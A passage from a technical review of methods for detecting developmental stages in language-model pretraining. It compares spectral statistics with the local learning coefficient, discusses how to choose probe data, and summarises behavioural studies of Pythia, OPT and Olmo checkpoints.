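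If the loss along a direction behaves like w²ᵏ, the Fisher information falls like w²ᵏ⁻² as w approaches zero, and the direction contributes 1/(2k) to the LLC. How fast the Fisher information falls therefore shows how degenerate the direction is. Measuring it at one checkpoint gives only its current size, so a single measurement cannot replace an LLC estimate.

Shirodkar and Narayanan compute three statistics at a chosen layer. They timed the calculations on one checkpoint of a network with 500 units per hidden layer, using a single consumer GPU.

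| Statistic | Computation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest singular value of the activations | Stack the layer's activations on many examples in a matrix and decompose it | 38 milliseconds |
| Smallest positive eigenvalue of the gradient covariance | Record the gradient at the layer for each example, average the products of its entries, and decompose the resulting matrix | 16 milliseconds |
| Log-volume of the gradient covariance | Add the logarithms of the same matrix's positive eigenvalues | Almost none beyond the previous row |
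| LLC, for comparison | 4,400 forward-backward passes | 4,890 milliseconds |

Computing the smallest singular value takes only one forward pass and remains practical in large models. Estimating the gradient covariance takes many more examples, at least 100 per unit of layer width, and the compute needed to decompose it grows with the cube of the width. Shirodkar and Narayanan call this prohibitive for large language models.

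That may be too pessimistic. A layer 10,000 units wide would need gradients at a million tokens, or about 31 passes of 32,768 tokens each. Decomposing its covariance takes roughly 10¹³ operations, while one such pass through the example model takes about 10¹⁶. However, the decomposition needs 64-bit numbers, which GPUs process more slowly.

Numerical precision could be a more serious problem. In one test that ranked networks by width, the smallest eigenvalue's correlation with width was 0.96 when computed in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.10 when computed with the usual 32-bit method. Converting a large model's 16-bit activations to 64 bits cannot restore the small differences that rounding has removed.

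### Tests of the dead-direction statistics

The first test used the small regression models on which Shirodkar and Narayanan had checked their LLC estimates. Across 14 combinations of network width and task complexity, the three statistics ranked the networks in nearly the right order, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.98 in absolute value. The LLC reached 0.98, but multiplying the width by the task's rank gave 0.99. Shirodkar and Narayanan accept that this test cannot show their statistics are better than a crude measure of size.

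A harder test was whether the log-volume could be used to count dead directions. If r eigenvalues each fall tenfold, the smallest eigenvalue falls tenfold whatever r is, but the sum of the logarithms falls by r × log 10. With r dead directions, the log-volume should therefore fall r times as fast as with one. In linear networks of four to eight layers, it fell 1.96, 3.13 and 3.97 times as fast with two, three and four dead directions.

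This is the best evidence for the theory, though the setting was favourable because Shirodkar and Narayanan arranged the initial weights so that the dead directions were known in advance. The results varied more as the number of directions grew, and the method failed on one eight-layer network that started too close to the noise level.

For the one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, LLC estimates had shown no consistent relation to width, but all three dead-direction statistics fell as the width grew from 32 to 256. The smallest eigenvalue at one layer fell from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²⁴. Width is a poor substitute for a known answer, though, because a wider layer has more eigenvalues, which tends to make the smallest one smaller and adds terms to the log-volume. The extra terms do not explain all of the change in log-volume, whose magnitude grew by a factor of 19 while the width grew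 by a factor of 8.

Training curves are more relevant to finding stages. In a small network that learned to multiply three hidden inputs out of 30, accuracy on new examples jumped after about 7,000 steps. After the network had learned the task, the smallest singular value fell by a factor of several thousand. Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute this fall to weight decay, which moves the weights toward smaller values that compute the same function.

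In a large run, such a change could trigger a false alarm, because the statistic would move sharply while the model's behaviour stayed the same. The LLC changed by only about 10% over the same period, but this is weak evidence that it is more reliable here, because its sampler settings on this task failed the quality checks that Shirodkar and Narayanan later adopted.

The statistics did change during one known transition, in a tiny network that learned to store six features in two dimensions. When the network reorganized these features at around step 250, the smallest singular value rose eightfold, the smallest eigenvalue fell by a factor of 540, and the LLC fell by about two-thirds. But Shirodkar and Narayanan state that their measures do not currently reproduce the plateaus and jumps that Hoogland and colleagues found in the LLC, and they recommend keeping the LLC for detecting developmental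 stages.

### Readings from finished language models

*Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) extended the work to 14 language and vision transformers with 160 million to 35 billion parameters. Nine of them use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a layer's activations, rescales them, multiplies each by a learned factor γᵢ, and adds a constant. Because the activations sum to zero once the mean is subtracted, dividing each LayerNorm output by its γᵢ and adding up the results gives the same total for every input. The outputs therefore never vary in the direction whose components are 1/γᵢ.

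Anyone can compute this direction from the γᵢ without running the model. In the untrained versions of all nine LayerNorm models, it matched the measured direction of least variation to four decimal places. The five models with RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction, had no such direction. The test can identify a model's architecture, but it doesn't measure learning, because the direction exists before training starts.

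Training did create further dead directions, in which the trained Pythia models' activations varied far less than in the one that LayerNorm creates. Shirodkar and Narayanan compared only untrained and finished models, so they cannot say when those directions appeared or whether they appeared abruptly. Someone could check this using Pythia's public checkpoints.

They also found that the smallest singular value usually did not fall below its starting value as activations passed through a model's layers. The exception was Gemma 4-31B, where the drop showed the depth at which a direction was lost. This suggests that the statistic could help find faults in individual layers of a large model, even if it does not reveal developmental stages.

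Other researchers have proposed related spectral monitors. Jha and Reagen measure how evenly activations in feed-forward blocks spread across directions, and Xu compares the singular values of successive weight updates. Shirodkar and Narayanan cite both methods but do not experimentally compare them with their own.

### Cost and evidence compared

Among the measures in the table, only the LLC has located several independently supported stage boundaries in a language model, and that model had about 3 million weights. The compute figures are for one checkpoint. A pass means a forward-backward pass unless labelled a forward pass, and the batch sizes differ.

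| Measure | Cost per reading | Largest model tested | Confirmed stage boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian sharpness | Up to hundreds of Hessian-vector products | 410 million parameters (Billa) | Statistics from the Hessian found one of four in a small regression model |
| Critical sharpness, with the update direction available | 5–6 forward passes | About 100 million | No |
| Critical sharpness, from public weights | Equivalent of about 400 passes | 7 billion | No; the curve largely follows the learning rate |
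| Effective rank of activations (RankMe) | Forward passes over 200 examples per task | 2.8 billion (Billa) | An early low point, but Billa matched no change in mechanism to it |
| Effective rank of per-example gradients | 200 separate gradients per task | 85 million (Billa) | No; it usually changed too late |
| Smallest singular value of activations | 1 forward pass and a decomposition | 35 billion, finished models only | Known transitions in toy models only |
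| Smallest eigenvalue and log-volume of the gradient covariance | Gradients for at least 100 examples per unit of width, and a decomposition | One-layer transformer of width 256 | Known transitions in toy models only, for the eigenvalue |
| LLC | 400 to 4,400 passes, or many more | 6.9 billion | Yes, in a 3-million-parameter language model |

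## Choosing the text on which statistics are computed

All the measures compared above need probe data, and the choice of text affects which stages they can reveal. Suppose chess notation makes up one token in a thousand of a general web sample. If a model suddenly learns the notation and its loss on those tokens falls by 0.5, the average loss over the whole sample falls by only 0.0005.

A narrow test set has the opposite weakness, because it covers only the abilities its maker thought of. A chess test would easily detect that change, but nobody would have written a test for counting spaces, which seems to underlie the "spacing fin" in the two-layer model.

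### One model, many kinds of text

The LLC depends on the data as well as the weights, so researchers can compute it on different texts at the same checkpoint. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) calls an LLC computed on a chosen text a data-refined LLC. The sampler draws its batches from that text, and both losses in the LLC formula are computed on it. Researchers can also restrict the sampler to the weights of one attention head, which gives an LLC for that head on that text.

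They applied this to the two-layer model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. The texts included children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts from four fields, several human languages, and code. On everything except code, the curve looked like the original shifted up or down, so it would have shown roughly the same stages. The values were highest for mathematics abstracts and lowest for economics abstracts.

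The third stage, in which the LLC falls, was the least stable. The fall flattened out on the children's stories and the other human languages, and it came slightly earlier on most of the remaining texts, between steps 5,500 and 8,000. Wang and colleagues think a higher nβ, which they had raised to 30, is a more likely cause than the text. But they list only one set of sampler settings for the new estimates, and using the same nβ on every text would not by itself explain why the fall remained on some texts and flattened on others. They also trained the model from three more seeds, and in some of these runs the LLC of the whole model never fell. The LLCs of the heads that predict common sequences always began to fall after the second stage, so the whole-model LLC could hide a change that still occurred in those heads.

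The results differed on code because it repeats variable names and syntax, which an induction head can exploit. As Wang and colleagues had predicted, the induction heads had higher LLCs on code than on general text, and the heads that predict common sequences had lower ones. The two induction heads ended training with nearly equal LLCs on general text, but on code one was clearly higher. When the researchers disabled each head in turn, the head with the higher LLC on code mattered more for repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters. The LLC curves on code also showed that the two heads developed several thousand steps apart, a gap that a single stage boundary for induction would hide.

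A model trained on a mixture of text may not be at a minimum of the loss on one narrow kind, such as code. The sampler may then drift to weights that predict code better than the checkpoint does, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative. A team should therefore check the sampling curves separately for each kind of text.

### Small models as a reference

The target does not have to be the actual next token. Wang and colleagues also trained a zero-layer model, which has no attention heads and can predict the next token only from the current one, and a one-layer model, which can learn simple multigrams. They then measured how far the two-layer model's predictions were from those of each reference model:

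loss = average over positions of Σ p_ref(t) · log( p_ref(t) / p_model(t) )

The sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary, and the loss is zero where the two models' predictions match. The loss should fall while the larger model learns to match the reference model and rise once it learns to predict better. In the experiment, the zero-layer reference revealed the bigram stage and the one-layer reference revealed the multigram stage.

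During the third stage, the LLC measured against the one-layer reference began to fall for multigram heads in the first layer while still rising for those in the second, which suggested that the first layer was losing simple sequences. When Wang and colleagues checked individual heads, they found that prediction of "ago" in phrases like "years ago" had moved from a first-layer head to a second-layer one. They also found that a second-layer head had come to rely on first-layer heads to close nested brackets. Hoogland told Filan, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, that he expects to see signals of this kind more generally in larger models.

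Training reference models of this size adds almost no compute to a large run. But the team can use them to date only the simplest stages, and only if it saves closely spaced early checkpoints.

### Grouping tokens by susceptibility

Choosing texts by subject still relies on human categories. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) instead groups tokens by how a model responds to them. It uses susceptibilities, the statistic behind the maps of the two-layer model. A susceptibility relates changes in one component, such as an attention head, to the loss on one token compared with the overall loss.

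This number also describes how the component responds to a change in the data. Suppose the token, in its context, gets a small extra weight ε, and the original data gets weight 1 − ε. The response to a set of data is the average susceptibility of its tokens. This average is zero over the original data, because the differences between each token's loss and the overall loss cancel out, so the response to the new mixture is ε times the token's susceptibility. Two tokens that the model predicts for similar reasons should produce similar responses across its components.

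Gordon and colleagues computed these responses for Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, on 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, the public text collection on which the Pythia models trained. With 32 components, each of the 780,000 tokens had a list of 32 numbers. Cluster C95 shows how the grouping works:

1. Take an opening bracket that follows a function name in an algebra problem, as in p(n), and compute its 32 susceptibilities.
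2. Rescale the numbers and link the bracket to the 45 tokens with the most similar lists. Do the same for every other token.
3. Start a random walk at the bracket that follows the links and occasionally jumps back to the start. Rank the other tokens by how often the walk visits them.
4. Cut the ranking where the conductance is lowest. Conductance is the share of a group's total link weight that leads out of the group.

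The tokens above the cut, which are opening brackets after function names, form the cluster. Brackets that open a multiple-choice option, as in (a), belong to another cluster, C241, so the model responds differently to the same token in its two roles. Repeating the procedure from other starting points gave 510 clusters, which a language model labelled and the researchers reviewed.

They compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. For C95, one feature was unusually active on 93% of the cluster's sampled tokens but only 4% of tokens from other clusters. By their criterion, 259 clusters (50.8%) had a matching feature.

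That agreement is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass. Many clusters contain only one token, such as a comma in a particular setting, and the search covered 32,768 features in each of three layers. The features also came from Pythia-70M because no autoencoders were available for the smaller model. A better control replaced the sampler with plain random noise, which ignores the shape of the loss. This produced only 288 clusters and did not separate opening quotation marks from closing ones.

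The clusters remained cohesive in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, with conductance well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens. Since all these models trained on the same data, this shows that the patterns affect models of different sizes, but it doesn't show that the models process them in the same way. Clustering the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models and that responding to more patterns may blur the groups.

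Computing susceptibilities at every checkpoint of a large run currently takes too much compute to be practical. For the finished 1.4-billion-parameter model alone, the calculation took up to 4,800 GPU-hours (40 GPUs for up to five days). But a team could run the clustering once on a small model with the same tokenizer and training data, then track the large model's average loss on each cluster using only forward passes. Researchers can also group tokens by the shape of their loss curves, which requires no sampling.

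### Tests that stop being informative

A test set can stop being useful partway through a run. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B to separate sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a sentence from a model's activations. Average accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then stayed nearly flat until step 36,000.

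Each of the four test sets gave a different date for the same model. The last column shows how well a classifier could do from the words, without the model.

| What the sentences in each pair differ in | Step at which accuracy reached 70% | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 1,000 | 86% |
| One positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 5,000 | 63% |
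| Grammatical correctness | 6,000 | 59% |

The easier a set was to solve from the words alone, the earlier the model seemed to learn it. The first date therefore shows when the model began to separate certain vocabulary. Saying that it had begun to represent morality would be a much stronger claim.

The third set was a better test. In one of its sentence pairs, a man gives his last loaf to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. In the finished model, a probe trained on three types of sentence reached 85% accuracy on the fourth, compared with 60% for a word-based classifier. It is still uncertain when this distinction emerged in training, with estimates ranging from step 4,000 to step 7,000 across four ways of splitting the data.

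Reblitz-Richardson proposes a measure called fragility to track changes after a probe's accuracy levels off. The method adds random noise to the activations and records the critical noise, the smallest amount that pushes the probe's accuracy below 60%. If two checkpoints both score 95% but one separates the sentences by a wider margin, that one would tolerate more noise.

When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of the activations, the average critical noise was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000, showing no sign of a long later development. Without scaling, the average had fallen from 18.3 to 4.7, which suggested such a development, but the same noise disturbs small activations more than large ones. Scaling also removed most of the difference between early and late layers.

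One result partly held after this correction. Probe accuracy was nearly the same after fine-tuning the model on each of three texts, but the model's representations were most fragile after training on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong". The correction reduced this gap in fragility by about two-thirds, and the confidence interval for the remaining gap only just excluded zero.

The evidence from a larger model, Olmo 3 7B, is more limited. Reblitz-Richardson measured fragility at only five checkpoints, did not correct for activation size, and did not run three standard checks on probes, including one with paraphrased sentences. Fragility may help compare models, but it has not yet revealed a later stage of pretraining.

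### Loss by domain

Loss on many separate domains avoids this saturation because it rarely reaches a floor during pretraining. Paloma, which Ai2 released in 2023, measures loss on more than 500 domains, including individual Reddit forums and programming languages. It also showed that the most common strings in the vocabulary dominate the average loss, so even a single domain's average can hide changes in rare words.

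Paloma's texts are now old and widely available, while a later project, Uncheatable Eval, measures loss on newly published papers, code and news. For their small models, the Olmo 3 developers measured loss on correct answers to exam-style questions, which links the loss more directly to an ability. Comparisons between models often use bits per byte because tokenizers divide text differently, but loss per token is enough within one run.

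### How much text each domain needs

Suppose the losses on n tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of s. The variance of their sum is ns², so the variance of their average is s²/n, and its standard error is:

standard error = s / √n

If s is 3 and a domain has a million tokens, the standard error is 0.003.

But tokens in the same document are not independent. A document about an unfamiliar subject, for example, raises the loss on many of its tokens. If every document has m tokens and any two token losses in it have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

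standard error = (s / √n) · √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, a within-document correlation ρ of only 0.02 raises the standard error from 0.003 to 0.014. The million tokens then give the same precision as about 48,000 independent tokens. Using 10,000 documents of 100 tokens would lower the error to 0.005, but passages this short can't be used to study how the model uses a long context. Analysts can estimate the standard error without knowing ρ by averaging the loss within each document, then dividing the standard deviation of these averages by the square root of the number of documents.

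Comparing two checkpoints on the same documents is more precise because differences in difficulty between documents mostly cancel. If the change in loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the average change over 1,000 documents is about 0.0016. This is about three times the 0.0005 change in the general average from the chess example, but much smaller than the 0.5 fall in loss on chess notation itself.

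When every checkpoint is measured on the same text, this error limits how confident a team can be that a bend in the curve would appear in other text from the same domain, but it doesn't make the curve jitter between checkpoints.

### Held-out text, copies and changes of mixture

Developers should hold most probe data out of training. Otherwise the loss may fall because the model has memorised the passages. A small sample of training text is still useful if developers record when each document appeared in training. Comparing this sample with held-out text from the same source shows how much the model memorises and how quickly it forgets.

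Even after the chosen files are removed from the training data, copies from elsewhere on the web may remain. If the model trains on a copy, the loss on that document can fall suddenly and look like the start of a stage. Searching the training data for long matching passages will catch exact copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. The losses of individual documents help distinguish a copy from a new skill, since a new skill should lower the loss a little on many documents while a copy lowers it sharply on one or a few. Text published after the developers collected their data is safer, provided they don't add newer data for midtraining.

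The probe data must also stay the same when the training mixture changes. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 on web text and 1.0 on code. The same model has an average loss of 2.05 on a mixture of 70% web text and 30% code, and 1.75 on an equal mixture. If the training mixture changed this way at the start of midtraining, a team that took its probe data from the current mixture would find a false stage boundary there. The team should prepare samples of both mixtures before the run and compute statistics on both throughout.

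### A probe set for the example run

The following set would suit the example run. It assumes 1,000-token documents, all of which are held out except those sampled from the training text.

| Part | Tokens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining mixture | 5 million | Gives a reference curve for the whole run |
| Midtraining mixture | 5 million | Separates a change in the model from a change in the data |
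| Code | 5 million | Makes induction and other uses of repetition easier to detect |
| 40 other domains, 1,000 documents each | 40 million | Keeps rare subjects from disappearing in an average |
| Text newer than the training data | 2 million | Guards against copies |
| Training text with recorded dates | 2 million | Measures memorisation and forgetting |
| Sentence pairs and short tests | 1 million | Tracks specific abilities, with a words-only classifier for comparison |
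| Token clusters from a small model | None extra | Covers patterns that nobody thought to test |
| Predictions of zero-layer and one-layer models | None extra | Dates the simplest stages |

This comes to 60 million tokens. Computing the loss on all of them at 1,000 checkpoints would take about 0.1% of the training computation, or $17,000. The team should store the loss on every token so that it can regroup the tokens later without rerunning the model.

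Estimating the LLC on all 40 domains would take too much computation. Estimating it on only the two mixtures and code would cost about $66,000 at Timaeus's low budget. These texts also have larger samples, which reduce the risk that the sampler adapts to a few documents.

The team should also set aside a second sample of each domain and use it only at checkpoints around a suspected boundary. With more than 40 curves to inspect, some will bend by chance or because of a few odd documents. If a bend doesn't appear in the second sample, it probably has one of these causes.

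## Behavioural changes seen in openly released checkpoints

Behavioural tests need only a model's weights and some forward passes, so researchers have run them on many more models than they have LLC estimates, including models with up to 175 billion parameters. The results show the same rough order of learning, but most of the changes with clear timing happen within the first 10 billion tokens of training.

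### The retrospective design

Most of these studies take a finished checkpoint suite, run the same test on many of its checkpoints, and date each ability by the first checkpoint whose score passes a threshold. They then rank the abilities by date in each model and compare the rankings. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

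Here n is the number of abilities and d is the difference between an ability's ranks in the two models. If two models learn four abilities in the same order except that the middle two change places, ρ is 0.8.

If many models with different data and architectures learn abilities in the same order, that order is probably not an accident of one run. But comparing their checkpoints can't show why they share it. Models may learn one ability before another because the second depends on the first, or because the training text contains more examples of the first. Separating these explanations would require training new models on altered text.

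The spacing of the checkpoints also limits how precise the dates are. Abilities that appear between the same two checkpoints get the same date, and a change that appears and disappears between two checkpoints goes undetected.

### Induction heads, then and now

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) established the approach for this work in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, though they trained their own models and could experiment on them. They analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. To find induction heads, they tested which heads helped to continue a random sequence of tokens when it was repeated.

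In every model with more than one layer, such heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning jumped. Kendiukhov reports that the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 below the loss at the 50th before the jump and about 0.4 below it afterwards, whatever the model's size. A gap of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

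When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the jump in in-context learning shifted with them. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the in-context learning ability. For large models the evidence is only correlational, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge.

Later work has mostly clarified how the heads form in small models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tracked small transformers training on an artificial task. The loss dropped suddenly as the induction circuit formed. After training, cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, those heads had helped reduce the loss on their own, so both the model's mechanism and its performance had changed.

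The token count at which this happens varies. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges in a simplified two-layer transformer grows with the square of the context length. If large models behaved the same way, doubling the context length would make the heads take four times as long to emerge. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the induction heads formed between 0.87 and 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 2.5 to 5 billion for the jump that Olsson and colleagues reported.

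### OPT models up to 175 billion parameters

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared checkpoints of six OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the true token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8.

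At the same perplexity, models of different sizes made similar predictions and had similar average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Larger models reached a given accuracy after fewer tokens. Loss may therefore be a better basis than token count for matching checkpoints from small and large runs within one family.

Models of different sizes also learned in a similar sequence. Xia and colleagues generated text to which the 125-million-parameter model assigned high probability and the 30-billion-parameter model assigned low probability. Much of it was grammatical but made little sense. Early in training, models of every size became better at predicting such text. The smallest model stayed at that level, while the larger ones later assigned the text lower probabilities. This suggests that the models learn what is grammatical before they learn what is plausible.

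Six of the tasks looked like breakthroughs because accuracy rose sharply between one finished model and a larger one. Accuracy on these tasks fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint but grew smoothly overall. Xia and colleagues concluded that nothing they examined went through a phase change.

This is compatible with the induction-head result. Much of the analysis of individual tokens starts 10% of the way through training, or 30 billion tokens in, long after induction heads usually form. Averages over dozens of tasks could also hide jumps in a few of them.

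Later studies have both supported and qualified these conclusions. Kendiukhov's review cites evidence that pretraining loss predicts abilities better than parameter count does, but also experiments in which sudden jumps remained when researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent work in which overall loss poorly predicted performance on particular tasks. The OPT models were trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, which probably made perplexity look more reliable than it would across model families.

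### From word frequency to longer sequences

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested how well three simple properties of a word explain the probability that a model gives it. Their study is the most thorough comparison of early behaviour and covers more than 1,400 checkpoints.

| Models | Parameters | Runs | Training tokens | Checkpoints used per run |
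|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 10 for each of the five smallest sizes, 1 for each of the five largest | 300 billion | 20 |
| GPT-2 models from Stanford's Mistral project | 117 million and 345 million | 4 of each size | About 210 billion | 19 |
| New models with Pythia, Mamba and RWKV architectures | 130 to 169 million | 6 of each architecture | 2.1 billion | 10 |

Michaelov and colleagues trained the last group themselves. Unlike transformers, Mamba and RWKV carry a summary of the earlier text forward instead of attending back to it. Models of the three architectures that shared a random seed were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them could not come from the data.

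The test words came from web sentences that did not occur in any of the models' training data. The first property is the word's frequency in a training corpus. The second is its 5-gram probability, or how often it follows the previous four words. If a corpus contains "on the edge of" 1,000 times and "on the edge of town" 20 times, the 5-gram probability of "town" is 0.02. If the full sequence never occurs, the method drops the earliest word, repeats the calculation and multiplies the result by 0.4. The third property is semantic similarity, the cosine similarity between a standard vector for the word and the average vector of the words before it.

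For each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a linear regression to about 78,000 words:

log p_model(word) ≈ a × log frequency + b × log 5-gram probability + c × similarity

They rescaled all the variables to the same spread, so the coefficients a, b and c show how strongly the model's predictions follow each property when the other two stay fixed. The three phases are periods in which these coefficients move in different ways:

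1. The frequency coefficient rises sharply from about zero, and the similarity coefficient rises with it. The 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero.
2. The frequency coefficient falls while the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply.
3. All three coefficients change more slowly and begin to settle.

The regression fits best when the frequency coefficient peaks, explaining 86% to 98% of the variance in log-probability across words, depending on the model. The fit worsens as the coefficient falls, but after the first few dozen to few hundred steps the regression always explains at least 50% of the variance, even in the 12-billion-parameter model. The results were almost the same on about 39,000 words left out of the fitting.

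Model size affects the strength of these changes more than their order. In larger models, the frequency coefficient falls further and the 5-gram coefficient rises higher. The fit also declines most in the largest Pythia models, at about the time they start to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Their predictions presumably depend increasingly on things the three properties don't measure, so the regression becomes less informative as the models become more capable.

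The order resembles the bigram and multigram stages of Hoogland and colleagues' small model. It also appears in models without attention, which suggests that it comes more from next-word prediction than from the transformer architecture. The evidence for separate stages is weaker. Michaelov and colleagues also correlated the models' predictions with word sequences of each length from one to five, and the correlations peaked one after another. This looks more like steady progress toward longer sequences than three distinct periods. The start of the third phase is especially vague because the method sets no threshold for how slowly the coefficients must change.

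Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 model entered them later than the smaller one. Measuring training in tokens instead of steps did not bring the models' timings closer together. Even the models trained on only 2.1 billion tokens went through the whole sequence.

This statistic would be easy to add to a large run. If each test sentence has about 20 tokens, one reading takes forward passes over 1.6 million tokens, and readings at all 1,000 checkpoints of the example run would cost less than $1,000. Counting word sequences in 20 trillion tokens would be harder, but the results barely changed when Michaelov and colleagues counted the sequences in a corpus the model had not trained on, so a smaller public corpus would probably be enough.

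### Word forms and word meanings

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested more specific knowledge on checkpoints of Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo-2 and Olmo 3. They wrote 32 pairs of endings, such as "I love books." and "I love book.", and tracked the probability of each. The full stop matters because, without it, "I love book" could be the start of "I love book clubs".

Averaged over all pairs, GPT-2's results were flat at first, then improved quickly and levelled off, as Pythia's did. By the plateau, Pythia and Olmo 3 gave the correct ending roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

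Olmo 3's batches are twice as large as Pythia's, which accounts for only part of its later plateau. Some individual pairs gave odd results that the average does not show. Every model gave "This book is my" a higher probability than "This book is mine", probably because "is my" is so common. After "Smiles indicate", Pythia's models of 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters correctly favoured "happiness", but the 6.9-billion-parameter model favoured "happy". There were only 32 pairs and most models had one run, so it is hard to tell whether such reversals are more than chance.

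To estimate when a model learns what words mean, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared its vector for each test word at earlier checkpoints with its vector at the final checkpoint. In Pythia, the vectors began to approach their final direction well after 1 billion tokens and settled after about 100 billion. In Olmo 3, they settled at about 2 trillion. The researchers conclude that models master word forms before word meanings.

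The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Similarity to the final checkpoint must reach 1 at the end of any run, whether or not the model is still learning meanings, and vectors change less as the learning rate falls. The two plateaus also begin at almost the same fraction of training. Pythia's begins after 100 billion of its 300 billion tokens (33%), and Olmo 3's after 2 trillion of its 5.9 trillion (34%). This would be surprising if the models needed a certain amount of text to learn meanings, but expected if the plateau mainly reflects the length of the run. A test of meaning that did not refer to the final checkpoint would show which explanation is right.

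### How much happens early

| Change | Models | Training tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word forms begin to pull ahead | Pythia, GPT-2 | By about 100 million |
| The three word properties explain at least half of the variance in predictions | Pythia, 70 million parameters and above | By 134 million |
| Predictions pass through all three phases | New Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models | Within 2.1 billion |
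| In-context learning jumps | Transformers of Olsson and colleagues | 2.5 to 5 billion |
| Preference for correct word forms levels off | Pythia | 1 to 10 billion |
| Preference for correct word forms levels off | Olmo 3 | 10 to 100 billion |

Except for the late plateau in Olmo 3, all of these changes are over by 10 billion tokens. That is 0.05% of the example run's training text and halfway to its first checkpoint, if the checkpoints are evenly spaced. A frontier model could easily reach each point later, as Olmo 3 did, but even a tenfold delay would put these changes in the first 0.5% of the run.

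### Later in pretraining

The best evidence on what follows comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested OLMo-2, Olmo 3, Pythia, and the LLM360 models Amber and Crystal, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, naming a country's capital or finding a fact in a passage. Another 38 tasks combined operations, such as changing "run" to its gerund and then to uppercase to get "RUNNING".

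The paper uses about 20 checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of each run. It describes them as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, although 20 checkpoints spread over a full trillion would be about 50 billion apart. With either spacing, everything in the table above could occur before the second checkpoint.

Models learned copying and simple pronoun questions first, followed by changes of case, grammatical forms and then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last, and some models never learned them. With a threshold of 80% accuracy, rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The correlation between Amber and Crystal was 0.87, despite their very different training mixtures.

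The agreement depends on how one defines when a model has learned a task. When Liu and colleagues used the first checkpoint to reach 80% of the model's own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair of models it was only 0.08. They argue that this relative threshold is misleading because a weak model can reach most of its best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the fixed threshold is also biased. All the tasks a model never learns tie for last place, so two models can agree partly because both fail the same tasks. For example, most of the tasks that required reversing a word stayed near zero throughout. The shared order may therefore reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as the order in which models learn them.

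Some of the dates are also imprecise because three of the logic tests have only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model guessing at random would get at least 10 right 1.9% of the time, and would have about a 32% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by also requiring three consecutive checkpoints above the threshold. The average correlation was still 0.79, so lucky scores don't explain the overall agreement, though they could still make the dates for individual tasks wrong.

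It is less certain that models learn combined tasks after their parts. This order held in 54 of 76 comparisons. In 19 others, models learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in the remaining three they learned it before both. These three all involved finding a first letter, a simple operation that may have been harder for the models to recognise from the examples in the prompt than to carry out.

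Liu and colleagues suggest using the order to check whether a run is ahead of or behind schedule. They also reconstructed the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks that produced similar activations, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. The reconstruction at each step used the other tasks' scores at that same step, so it estimates a missing curve but doesn't forecast later scores.

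Other abilities may hardly develop in pretraining. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues gave models lists of ten words and measured the probability of choosing each of the 120 possible groups of three. When asked for very different words, Pythia and Olmo 3 gave the ten most varied groups about 10/120 of the probability at the end of training, no more than chance. In a word puzzle whose answer was "chair", they ranked "rock" above "chair", apparently because "rocking" was one of the clues.

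### After the main phase

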